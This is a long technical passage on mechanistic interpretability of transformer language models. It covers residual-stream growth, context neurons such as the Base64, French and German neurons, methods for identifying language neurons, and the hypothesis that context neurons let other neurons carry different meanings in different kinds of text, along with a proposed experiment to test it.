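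The stream's growth weakens the argument that features must be deleted from a crowded stream, because old features gradually interfere less with new ones. But growth also weakens useful features relative to the rest of the stream. A feature that later layers still need would have to grow by 4.5 per cent per layer to keep its share of the stream, so amplifying it would be useful. Growth also doesn't reduce the interference between two old features relative to their own strength.

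Some neurons affect the whole residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium whose output vector is unusually large but has almost no direct effect on token scores. When they raised its activation, the residual stream vector became longer, so normalisation shrank all the token scores. The model's predictions usually became less certain, but the ranking of the correct token hardly changed.

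Attention heads can also limit crowding in the residual stream by writing less to it. Heads often put all their attention on the first token of a text, which has the same content every time. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output for that token was about 19 times shorter than its average output for other tokens, so attending to it almost switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that make particular heads attend to the first token. These neurons control what the heads write, so it doesn't have to be erased later.

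### Leaving unused information in place

An informal experiment with toy transformers suggests that models don't routinely delete information once it stops being useful. The models learned to predict sequences that depended for a time on a simulated coin toss. The researcher could still find the result of the toss in the residual stream after it had stopped mattering. Removing it then did not affect accuracy, but removing it while it still mattered sharply increased the loss.

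Making the stream narrower did not by itself cause the models to drop the information, probably because attention could recover the result from earlier tokens, so the stream's width didn't truly limit memory. When the sequences contained many coin tosses that no longer mattered, narrower models did lose information, starting with the oldest results. This fits the idea that models discard information when space is short, but it doesn't show whether they erased the old results or stopped writing them to the stream.

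*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives another example of unused information. In its two-layer sorting models, the first attention layer's output was no longer needed in the stream once the first feed-forward layer had read it, since subtracting it then did not affect the model's decisions. The models had probably left this output in place, because if the feed-forward layer had already erased it, subtracting it again would have left its negative in the stream.

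Small models trained on simple tasks may have plenty of room to store features, so we can't infer much from these results about how often large language models delete them. The results do show that a feature can remain in the residual stream long after its last use. The toy-transformer researcher proposes a stricter test with a state-space model, which has to carry its memory forward because it can't use attention to look back at earlier tokens.

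## What context neurons are

Context neurons stay active throughout text of one kind and seem to carry features that are useful for the whole text. For example, whether a page is in French affects the prediction of every word on it, so a model would gain nothing by deleting that feature partway through.

### The Base64 neuron

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, found an early example while trying to make neurons easier to interpret. They trained transformers with an activation function that lets the largest activations in a layer suppress the smaller ones, turning (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), for instance. This suppression encourages each feature to depend on few neurons.

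In a one-layer model, researchers found a neuron that seemed to fire only on Base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. Base64 often appears in web addresses, and it encodes "hello" as "aGVsbG8=". Because no later layer could change the neuron's output, the researchers could calculate its effect on every token score directly from the weights. It raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. This effect matched the text that activated the neuron, and the two findings together are better evidence that it is specific to Base64 than either is alone.

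Larger models had neurons that responded to one token in one context. Three neurons in early layers fired on the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none fired on the English "die". Other neurons distinguished the character "<" in Python from the same character in web pages. These neurons are narrower than context neurons because they need a particular token as well as a particular kind of text.

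### Languages, code and document sources

Gurnee and colleagues searched for context neurons in the Pythia models, using sparse probes limited to one neuron each. They used European Parliament proceedings in nine languages, source files in nine programming languages, and documents from nine parts of the Pile, the models' training dataset. They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a passage, then looked for the neuron whose average best predicted the passage's label.

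A neuron's average activation can be misleading because it doesn't distinguish strong activity on a few tokens from weak activity on many. If a fifth of the tokens in a French passage are nouns, a neuron with an activation of 5 on nouns and 0 elsewhere has the same average as one with an activation of 1 on every token. The researchers therefore also recorded the promising neurons' activations token by token, and found neurons that were active on most tokens of French text, code in the Go programming language or US patents, and on few tokens elsewhere. Most of these neurons were in the middle layers.

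To investigate what the neurons might do, they compared each neuron's average activation on each token across contexts and selected the tokens with the largest differences. One neuron in Pythia 1B was active on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Many languages use this keyword, but what follows it varies. In Go it is often "nil", where Python would have "None". A context neuron could therefore help later layers interpret an ambiguous token.

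Gurnee and colleagues then fixed individual neurons at zero and measured the loss. For a context neuron, this clearly raised the loss on text of the matching kind and barely changed it on other text. The small effect on other text was expected, because a neuron that is already close to zero on English text changes little there when it is fixed at zero. The higher loss on matching text shows that the model uses the neuron's output.

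### Why removing one neuron matters less in a larger model

In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8 per cent on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The published examples are language neurons for the smaller model and document-source neurons for the larger one, so the two figures may not concern the same feature. The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, but two measurements are too few to establish a rule.

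One possible reason is that neurons in larger models are more specialised. Elhage and colleagues found several cases where a neuron in a small model seemed to split into more specific ones in a larger model. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers became separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. If a neuron matters on only 2 per cent of French tokens, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 10 per cent, the average loss on French rises by about 0.2 per cent.

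Alternatively, several neurons may carry the same signal. If ten neurons contribute equally to a "French" direction, removing one leaves 90 per cent of the signal, which may be enough for later layers. Later components may also compensate for the loss, as they do in self-repair.

A neuron may also respond to a feature without being the model's main source of it. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked people's gender and occupation, but removing them individually had very little effect on the model's ability to answer questions about those properties. The researchers suggested that earlier layers had already computed the information, or that other neurons duplicated it.

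Removing neurons in groups would help distinguish these explanations. If each neuron handles different tokens, the damage from removing a group should be close to the sum of the damage from removing each member alone. If the neurons duplicate one another, removing the group should do much more damage than that sum.

Context neurons can have weaker effects without being harder to find. On average, single neurons and small groups of neurons predicted programming languages better in larger Pythia models. A neuron can therefore become a better indicator of the context while the model depends on it less.

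### Gathering evidence about the context

A single token is rarely enough to identify the language of a text. "Table" is both an English and a French word, and even "les" can appear in an English sentence about Les Misérables. The model therefore has to combine clues from many positions. An attention head that attends broadly can average these clues, and a feed-forward neuron can then apply a threshold to the result.

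Suppose e is the average evidence for French, where 0 means none and 1 is already convincing. A neuron that computes ReLU(e − 0.3) ignores the occasional French word in an English text. However, its activation keeps growing with the evidence, although a text with twice as many clues is no more French once the matter is settled. Two neurons can cap the signal:

ReLU(e) − ReLU(e − 1)

This equals e when e is between 0 and 1, and is 1 for any higher e. The second neuron is active only on text that is clearly French. A researcher who saw only its activations might therefore label it a French neuron, although its function is to limit the first neuron's effect.

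Gurnee and colleagues suggest that feed-forward neurons might act as thresholds or caps, but they don't show that their context neurons work this way. The first layer of GPT-2 Small provides more direct evidence of how such neurons collect information about context.

### Finding context neurons from the weights

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads in that layer that spread their attention over many earlier tokens and depend only weakly on what those tokens are. The weight that a head gives a token is

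(positional preference × content score) / total

where the total adds up the same product for every token the head can see. This total normally makes attention hard to analyse, because changing one token changes the weights of all the others. But when a head averages over many tokens, the total stays fairly stable, much as the average word length varies little from one long passage to another.

Gibson measured the totals once, on a single calibration text, and treated them as constants. The combined input from six heads to a neuron is then approximately

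p₁c(t₁) + p₂c(t₂) + p₃c(t₃) + …

Here pᵢ depends only on the position of token tᵢ, and c(tᵢ) is a fixed number for each vocabulary item, which Gibson calculates from the weights. Suppose a neuron's c is 20 for British spellings such as "favour", −20 for American spellings such as "favor", and 0 for neutral words, and the heads weight 100 tokens equally. Each British spelling then adds 0.2 to the neuron's input, and each American spelling subtracts 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the neuron fires when British spellings outnumber American ones by three or more.

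Neuron 704's most positive tokens include "favour", "whilst" and "behaviour", and its most negative include "color", "gotten" and "neighborhood". It was not active on the calibration text, so the method found it without an example of the text it responds to. Gibson found more than 100 neurons with strong contributions of this kind, including neurons for astronomy, religious texts and code.

On 1,000 web texts, the approximate and true contributions of the six heads had a median correlation of about 0.95 across these neurons. The approximation is less accurate when a text has an unusual proportion of common words such as "the" and "of", which is why it underestimated the input to the religious neuron on a passage from the Bible.

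The calculation fixes the current token as "the" and covers only some of the neuron's inputs, so it cannot rule out that neuron 704 also responds to something unrelated. It also works only in the first layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found most of their context neurons in middle layers. Gibson's separation of position from content doesn't apply to the many newer models that encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. In those models, a head may attend more to one token at some distances and to a different token at others.

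### The case for a dedicated neuron

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a model might dedicate a neuron to French, even though superposition would let it represent more features. They argue that features like this are important enough to protect from interference, and that a feature with many degrees of evidence is harder to store in superposition than a yes-or-no feature.

The binary toy model makes the first argument more precise. If French has importance 1 and is present on a share p of tokens, adding a rare, independent feature with importance I to French's dimension is worthwhile only when p is below I / (1 + I). If the rare feature is a hundredth as important as French whenever it occurs, French must be present on less than about 1 per cent of tokens. If the two are equally important, the limit is half of tokens. To get its own dimension, French must therefore be common and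 also matter more on each token than the features that might share with it. Nobody has measured whether it does in language models.

The calculation also assumes that the two features sometimes occur together. French and Japanese almost never do, so they could share a dimension with almost no interference. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that even important features may share neurons with rare features that they don't occur with. The argument is a reason to keep other features of French text off the French neuron, but not features that occur only in other text.

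The second argument is that interference can be confused with a weak signal. Suppose interference gives a false reading of 0.3 for French. If French is always either 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.5 removes the error. If French can take any value in between, the false reading is indistinguishable from weak but real evidence of French.

Toy models offer some support for this argument, because they fit many more memorised examples than continuous features into two dimensions. But only one memorised example is present at a time, which also makes it easier for examples to share dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous values. The argument also applies better to the evidence that a text is French than to the resulting French feature. Once a pair of neurons has capped the signal, that feature is close to yes-or-no again, and later layers could store it in superposition more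 easily.

### Why monosemanticity is hard to establish

The French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found also fired in non-French text, on French names and other words strongly associated with France. Many of their code neurons stopped firing inside comments, which are part of a program but consist of ordinary prose. Whether these cases count as exceptions depends on the definitions of "French" and "code".

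The most positive tokens for neuron 704 include "London", "BBC" and "NHS" as well as British spellings. An American article may contain these names too, but they are still good evidence that a text uses British English. A neuron that adds up clues will respond to every useful clue, including names, so the French neuron may respond to names without representing a second feature.

The French passages all came from parliamentary proceedings, which share a style and a range of topics. Gurnee and colleagues warn that their probes may therefore have picked up style or topic instead of language.

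Very rare features are harder to find. Suppose the French neuron also fires on a chemical abbreviation that occurs once in every 10 million tokens. A random sample of a million tokens has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. Looking at the texts that activate the neuron most won't help if French activates it more strongly. Researchers would have to search separately through text where they expect no French, and could still miss the abbreviation.

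A summary can hide even features that appear in the sample. Suppose a neuron fires on all 1,000 title tokens in a sample of a million, and on 0.2 per cent of the other tokens. It would look like an almost perfect title detector on a chart comparing the two groups, but two thirds of the tokens that activate it are not in titles. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron like this. Its F1 score for detecting scientific paper titles was above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations and section headings for the rest, so the neuron seems to represent headings in general.

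Weak activations can also be overlooked. Elhage and colleagues originally judged neurons by the texts that activated them most, but later warned that this shows only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it is strongly active. One of them had sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Their models rescale each layer's activations after the activation function, and once rescaled, many of the neuron's weaker activations had nothing to do with either word.

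### Language neurons in larger models

Recent studies of multilingual models look for sets of language neurons instead of single ones. The simplest definition, which *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses as a baseline, selects neurons that are active throughout the sentences of a language. This gives large sets that overlap heavily between languages.

The standard alternative, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates how often each neuron is active in each language, scales these rates to add up to 1, and computes their entropy. The entropy is low when most of the activity belongs to one language. For example, a neuron that is active on 80 per cent of French tokens and 2 per cent of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of 0.9 bits, while one that is equally active in all seven has 2.8 bits. *Language Arithmetics* (2025)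 keeps the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy, after removing those that are rarely active, so the number of language neurons depends largely on the cutoff the researchers choose.

Entropy depends only on whether activations are positive, so it misses a neuron that is always active but responds much more strongly to French. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead measures how much each neuron's activation distributions for two languages overlap, and selects the neuron if the distributions for one language or group of languages are clearly separate from the rest.

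In Llama 3.1 8B, this method selected 2,972 neurons that each stood out for one of seven languages. The researchers then replaced the activations of each language's neurons with their average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, the average damage per neuron to the target language was about five times that for neurons selected by the entropy method.

The difference between the methods was clearest for English. Removing the English neurons chosen by two entropy-based methods had no measurable effect, whereas removing those chosen by the new method raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47. Some of the neurons chosen by the new method had negative activations on English text. The entropy-based methods count these as inactive, but a gated neuron can still affect the output when its gate value is negative. Some of these neurons might be better described as detectors of text that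 isn't English.

Chinese had almost no effective neurons of its own. Removing the neurons specific to Chinese raised the loss on Chinese Wikipedia text by only 0.01, but removing 232 neurons that Chinese shared with Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The researchers attribute this to the characters the two writing systems share. These neurons may therefore represent a script, or something else common to both languages, rather than a language.

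Programming languages show a similar pattern. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the entropy method to 11 programming languages and English. For some languages, removing the neurons selected for that language hurt it no more than it hurt the others. Neurons specific to C# and Java were especially hard to isolate because these languages resemble several others. In CodeLlama 7B, only the English neurons had a clearly larger effect on their own language than on the others.

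These results weaken the idea that each important context gets one dedicated neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the seven languages has about 425 selected neurons on average, and some contexts share most of theirs. But the experiments removed whole sets at once, so they don't show whether any individual neuron is monosemantic or how much the neurons in a set duplicate one another.

*Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons specific to a culture and neurons specific to a language. Removing only the culture neurons that didn't also respond to a language caused about 76 per cent as much damage as removing all of them. Removing random neurons had a negligible effect. Larger models may therefore represent France and the French language partly with different neurons, even if the French neuron in a small Pythia model responds to both the language and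 French names.

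## Whether context neurons let other neurons be shared

The same neuron could represent one feature in Python code and an unrelated feature in romance novels, as long as later layers also receive a signal indicating the kind of text. Context neurons could supply that signal. Fewer neurons could then carry the same number of features, which would save space in the activations without erasing anything.

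This suggestion combines ideas from two papers. The idea of sharing comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who give a toy example of superposition in which 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. In the example, the residual stream already contains information about the kind of text, and later layers use it to determine which of the two features made a neuron fire. Gurnee and colleagues don't present this as something they found in a model.

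The link to memory management comes from Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*. They studied a circuit that depends on a neuron for German text, and wrote, "we suspect it is associated with internal memory management and reducing superposition". They thought the circuit would reduce interference, because a detector for a German phrase would no longer respond by mistake to unrelated text. They did not claim that the detector had a second meaning in other languages, so the idea that context neurons manage storage by letting other neurons be shared is an inference from the two papers. Gurnee and Nanda worked on both, so the papers are not independent support.

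### What sharing would save

Suppose every text belongs to exactly one of ten contexts, and a layer has ten context neurons and 100 shared neurons. Each shared neuron has a different meaning in each context, so these 110 neurons can represent 1,000 features. In any one text, each shared neuron has only one meaning, so all 100 can be active together without confusion. The code that represents 161,700 word pairs with 100 neurons can represent far more features, but it fails when two pairs occur at once.

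Gurnee and colleagues point out that one could also describe each feature as a combination of its shared neuron and its context. Described this way, the layer has 1,000 feature directions in 110 dimensions, so this is a form of superposition.

Toy models give some reason to expect such an arrangement, since features that never occur together tend to share dimensions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a toy model with two independent groups of features, where features in the same group never occurred together. The two groups occupied orthogonal subspaces, and features overlapped only within their group. A neuron shared by ten mutually exclusive features would be the smallest case of this, a subspace with one dimension.

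Sharing reduces the number of neurons needed, but not the number of weights. A shared neuron still has one input vector and one output vector, so it cannot store ten times as much knowledge as an ordinary neuron.

### Two ways to read a shared neuron

A later neuron can check for a feature by combining the shared neuron with the context. If s is the shared neuron's activation and c is the context signal, both either 0 or 1, the later neuron computes

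ReLU(s + c − 1)

This is 1 only if both are active. Reading all 1,000 features this way takes 1,000 later neurons, so sharing neurons in one layer means adding neurons in the next. A feature needs no extra neuron if a later neuron would have read it anyway. For example, a neuron that combines a Python feature with the current token can take the context as one more input.

The other method adds the two signals and needs no later neurons. Suppose a shared neuron adds 4 to the scores of one Python word and one romance word. The Python context neuron subtracts 6 from every romance word, and the romance context neuron subtracts 6 from every Python word. In Python text, the Python word gets a total of 4 and the romance word gets −2. Since a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, the Python word is about 400 times as likely as the romance word. A single context neuron can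 do this for all 100 shared neurons.

Addition fails for words that both contexts use. "Class" starts a definition in Python and may describe a character's background in a novel. If the Python context neuron lowers the score of "class", it also makes the correct Python use less likely. Addition also corrects only the final token scores, so an attention head that reads the shared neuron alone still receives the same activation in both contexts.

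Neither method works well on mixed text, such as a novel that quotes code. The table shows the results when the shared neuron is active.

| Python signal, romance signal | AND: Python feature, romance feature | Addition: Python word, romance word |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 4, −2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −2, 4 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

The two meanings can't be told apart when both context signals are equally strong. The same is true at the start of a text, before any evidence about the context has accumulated.

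A sudden change of context causes similar errors. The context-sensitive neurons that Gibson found in GPT-2 Small are in the first layer, so later layers can use their signal, but that signal depends on attention heads that average over many earlier tokens. If a head weights the last 100 tokens equally, then 20 tokens after the text switches from a novel to code, 80 of those 100 tokens are still from the novel.

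### Making one neuron fire for two reasons

Sharing also causes a problem at the neuron's input. Suppose a neuron should fire on "class" in Python and on "heart" in a romance novel, but not on "heart" in Python or "class" in a romance novel. No choice of weights and threshold can produce this pattern, for the same reason that one neuron can't detect only "high school" and "middle class".

The neuron could ignore the context and fire on both words everywhere. This works if "heart" is rare in code and "class" is rare in novels. Otherwise, an earlier layer has to separate the two uses of each word, which takes additional neurons.

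Gated neurons can avoid the conflict because they multiply two readings. If each word and context is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and we replace Swish with ReLU for simplicity, a suitable activation is

a = ReLU(class + romance) × (Python + heart)

This gives 1 × 1 = 1 for "class" in Python and for "heart" in a novel. It gives 0 × 2 = 0 for "heart" in Python and 2 × 0 = 0 for "class" in a novel. Other words give 0 in either context. But if both context signals are active, the neuron fires on every word. With three contexts and three words, no choice of weights gets every combination exactly right. A gated neuron could therefore serve two contexts, but serving ten would require input patterns that rarely appear in the wrong context.

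Engineers have built networks that share weights much more widely. In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored many models in a single set of parameters and retrieved them individually. Each model could be trained for thousands of steps without interfering much with the others. One method is to give each model its own random list of +1s and −1s, and multiply the input by that list before it reaches the shared weights. When one model's list is used, the other models contribute only something close to random noise. A language model would have to learn such a scheme by itself, and an ordinary context neuron only adds its output to the stream instead of multiplying other features by it.

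### The German neuron

Quirke and colleagues provide the most detailed account of how later layers use a context neuron. They studied a neuron in layer 3 (counting from 0) of Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. A threshold on its activation separated German from English parliamentary proceedings with an F1 score of 0.97. They compared only these two languages, so the score doesn't show how the neuron responds to a language closely related to German, such as Dutch.

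To remove the neuron's information, they fixed its activation at its average on English text. The fully trained model's loss on German text then rose by more than 10 per cent. They split this effect into direct and indirect parts. To measure the direct effect, they removed the neuron's information but restored later layers' normal activations, so only the neuron's own contribution to the token scores changed. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact but gave later layers the activations that result from removing its information.

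Both effects were large. The neuron directly raised the scores of common German tokens and left those of common English tokens almost unchanged. Its indirect effect came partly from what Quirke and colleagues call contextual n-grams. In these, feed-forward neurons in later layers detect token sequences common in German and raise the score of the token that completes each sequence, but only if the German neuron is active.

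They searched for three-token sequences, or trigrams, that the model predicted well with the German neuron and badly without it, mainly because of the indirect effect. They then placed each trigram after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common German tokens, to check that the model was completing the trigram itself and not using the meaning of the surrounding passage. For the 189 trigrams in their dataset, removing the neuron more than doubled the loss by the end of training. Because they chose these trigrams for their dependence on the neuron, the result doesn't show how common such dependence is.

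EleutherAI had saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part appeared.

| Checkpoint | State of the model |
|---|---|
| About 10 | It has learned most of the trigrams, and many German neurons have appeared |
| 13 | The neuron in layer 3 detects German with an F1 of 0.9 |
| 20 | Removing that neuron raises the loss on German text by 0.4 per cent |
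| 30 | Its F1 reaches 0.97, but the trigrams have depended on it very little so far |
| 100 | Removing it raises the loss on German text by more than 10 per cent |

The model could therefore detect German and complete the trigrams before it connected the two abilities. The connection then grew gradually, while the loss on the trigrams hardly improved. Quirke and colleagues call this a second-order circuit because it joins circuits that already worked separately. They had no firm explanation for why it formed, so they raised memory management as a possibility.

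Quirke and colleagues say that the learning rate schedule could explain the sudden change around checkpoint 10. The learning rate was still rising from a low starting value at that point, and the model's predictions for both German and English improved sharply at the same time. The schedule wouldn't explain the slow growth of the connection afterwards.

### Dependence without sharing

Sharing could explain why the connection grew without improving predictions of the trigrams. At first, the later neurons might respond only to German phrases and need no context signal. As training gave the same neurons meanings in other kinds of text, they would need the German signal just to predict the trigrams as well as before. Sharing would improve other predictions instead. If so, the later neurons should respond to more non-German phrases as they depend more on the German neuron. Quirke and colleagues'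 experiments don't test this.

The connection could also grow with no benefit at all. Let t be the evidence for a German phrase and g the German signal. Here are two possible detectors:

ReLU(3t − 2)

ReLU(t + 2g − 2)

In German text, where g is 1, both give 1 when the phrase is present and 0 when it is absent. If we set g to 0, the first still detects the phrase, but the second always gives 0. Training could replace the first with the second without changing the predictions, because German phrases almost always come with a German signal.

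The two detectors handle interference differently. Suppose other features produce a false reading of t = 0.7 in English text. The first detector outputs 0.1 and the second outputs 0, which is the benefit that Quirke and colleagues suggest. With the same false reading in German text, the first still outputs 0.1, but the second outputs 0.7. Relying on context can therefore reduce errors outside German while increasing them within it, so whether it helps overall depends on where the interference occurs.

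A context neuron can be useful even if no other neurons are shared. For example, "war" is a noun in English but means "was" in German, so a neuron that detects a German phrase containing "war" needs a signal for the language even if it detects nothing else. In that case, the context signal only distinguishes two uses of a token. The neuron would be shared only if it also had a different use in English.

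The later neurons may still be polysemantic. Quirke and colleagues note that contextual n-grams don't line up with single neurons, so several neurons probably contribute to each phrase. Similarly, the model identifies "social security" from the combination of three active neurons, so it doesn't need a context neuron to interpret each neuron.

### A simpler explanation

A context neuron may represent an important feature without letting other neurons be shared. We would still expect a neuron for German to change many token scores and affect many later neurons. Any feature that later layers combine with others will look like a gate. For instance, a neuron that detects "high school" depends on a signal for "high", but nobody would say that signal manages memory.

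The direct effect of the German neuron also fits both explanations. The additive scheme requires context neurons to favour words from their own context, but ordinary prediction requires this too, because German words are more common in German text. Raising the logits of German words has the same effect on their odds against English words as lowering the logits of the English words.

Detecting a context accurately is poor evidence that a neuron controls anything. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most lost this ability soon after checkpoint 10, and removing most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss for either language. In the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, removing a single context neuron had a very small effect, so any control there would have to involve several neurons.

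The simpler explanation does not assume that neurons are shared, and it accounts for most of what researchers have observed. It does not explain why the German circuit grew slowly, but the sharing hypothesis explains this only if the later neurons gained new meanings during the same period.

### Neurons whose meaning changes with the text

Some neurons seem to represent different things in different texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme, but the theme changed when the dataset did. One neuron's top sentences were about song lyrics when they came from a set of trivia questions, and about historical events when they came from Wikipedia.

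We would expect this from a shared neuron, but it could also come from a neuron that responds to many features with different strengths. Such a neuron's top examples from a dataset show only the strongest feature in that dataset. Weaker features may still activate it in the same texts, and the context would then not settle its meaning. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the BERT units as coordinates of the residual stream, where there is less reason to expect one feature per unit than in a feed-forward layer.

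Arora and colleagues found a more relevant example in a late feed-forward layer of Llama 3.1 8B, whose gated neurons can have negative activations. One neuron was strongly positive on the English pronoun "it" and strongly negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. This resembles the toy model that stores two features in opposite directions, and it makes sense for languages that rarely appear together. But the sign of the activation separates the two uses, so later layers don't need a context neuron to tell them apart. Both uses also involve singular nouns or pronouns, so they may be related. A neuron in the previous layer fired before forms of "be" in any language. If a feature is useful in every language, one neuron can represent it in all of them and still have a single meaning.

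### Separate neurons for different inputs

Mixture-of-experts models have a built-in way to choose neurons according to the input. Their feed-forward layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. A layer with ten experts of 100 neurons has 1,000 neurons, but if the router selects one expert, only 100 of them process a given token. As in the earlier example, there are 1,000 features, but here each has its own neuron and weights. If ordinary networks share neurons because they have too few, experts should reduce the sharing.

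In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared ordinary networks with mixtures of experts, using toy models that compress and reconstruct features. An ordinary network with six hidden dimensions represented 10 of 20 features, while a network with three experts of two dimensions each represented eight. Features in different experts did not interfere, although features within an expert still could. With the total number of parameters fixed, dividing the network into more experts reduced the number of features per dimension. The ordinary network usually reconstructed its inputs more accurately because it used superposition to represent more features. The features in these experiments occurred independently, so there were no contexts that the router could use to choose between experts.

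In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained sparse probes for 58 features in 12 real language models. Single neurons in experts predicted these features better than single neurons in ordinary feed-forward layers. The gap was largest for probes with one neuron, and it was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses all 7 billion.

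Part of this advantage may come from how Herbst and colleagues measured it. They evaluated each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. If 90 per cent of those tokens have a feature, a probe that always predicts the feature gets an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. The researchers also took the best result from any expert in any layer, which gives models with many experts more chances to produce a good neuron.

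Herbst and colleagues also found that experts specialize in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents, rather than in broad subjects like the ten contexts in the sharing example. Even an expert that worked only in one kind of text did a particular job there. If ordinary models do share neurons, the signals that determine a neuron's meaning may be similarly narrow, and a neuron for all German text would be too broad to provide most of them.

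The sharing hypothesis predicts that neurons in experts are less polysemantic. But this pattern is equally consistent with superposition that has nothing to do with context, because extra neurons relieve any kind of neuron shortage.

### Testing for shared neurons

A direct test would start by finding neurons that have one clear meaning in Python text and another in romance novels. Researchers would then remove the Python context signal while the model processes Python text. If later layers use that signal to interpret the shared neurons, errors should concentrate on tokens where those neurons are active. The model should also tend to wrongly predict the romance words that those neurons promote in novels.

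To see the size of the difference in the additive example, suppose each word's weight is e raised to its score, and all the other words in the vocabulary have a combined weight of 100. The table gives the resulting probability of one romance word in Python text.

| Shared neuron | With the Python signal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.09% | 26% |
| Inactive | 0.002% | 1% |

If the Python neuron is only an ordinary feature, removing it should make romance words somewhat more likely in general, and the shared neuron's activity should have little effect on which of them become more likely. If the sharing hypothesis is right, also fixing the shared neuron at zero should lower the probability from 26 per cent back to about 1 per cent.

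The AND scheme predicts a different error. Without a context signal, the later neurons for both meanings stay inactive, so the model loses the correct prediction but doesn't make the romance word more likely. The higher loss on German trigrams is compatible with this, but also with a detector that has only one meaning. Researchers would therefore also have to replace the Python signal with the romance signal. Both schemes predict that the shared neuron would then promote its romance word in the middle of a program.

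Pythia 70M would be a good model to start with, because a single neuron carries much of its German signal. In larger models, researchers would probably have to change a set of context neurons together. In Pythia 70M, they could first look for English phrases that activate the later neurons in the German circuit. They could then switch off the German neuron in German text, supply an English signal, and see whether the model starts to complete those English phrases.
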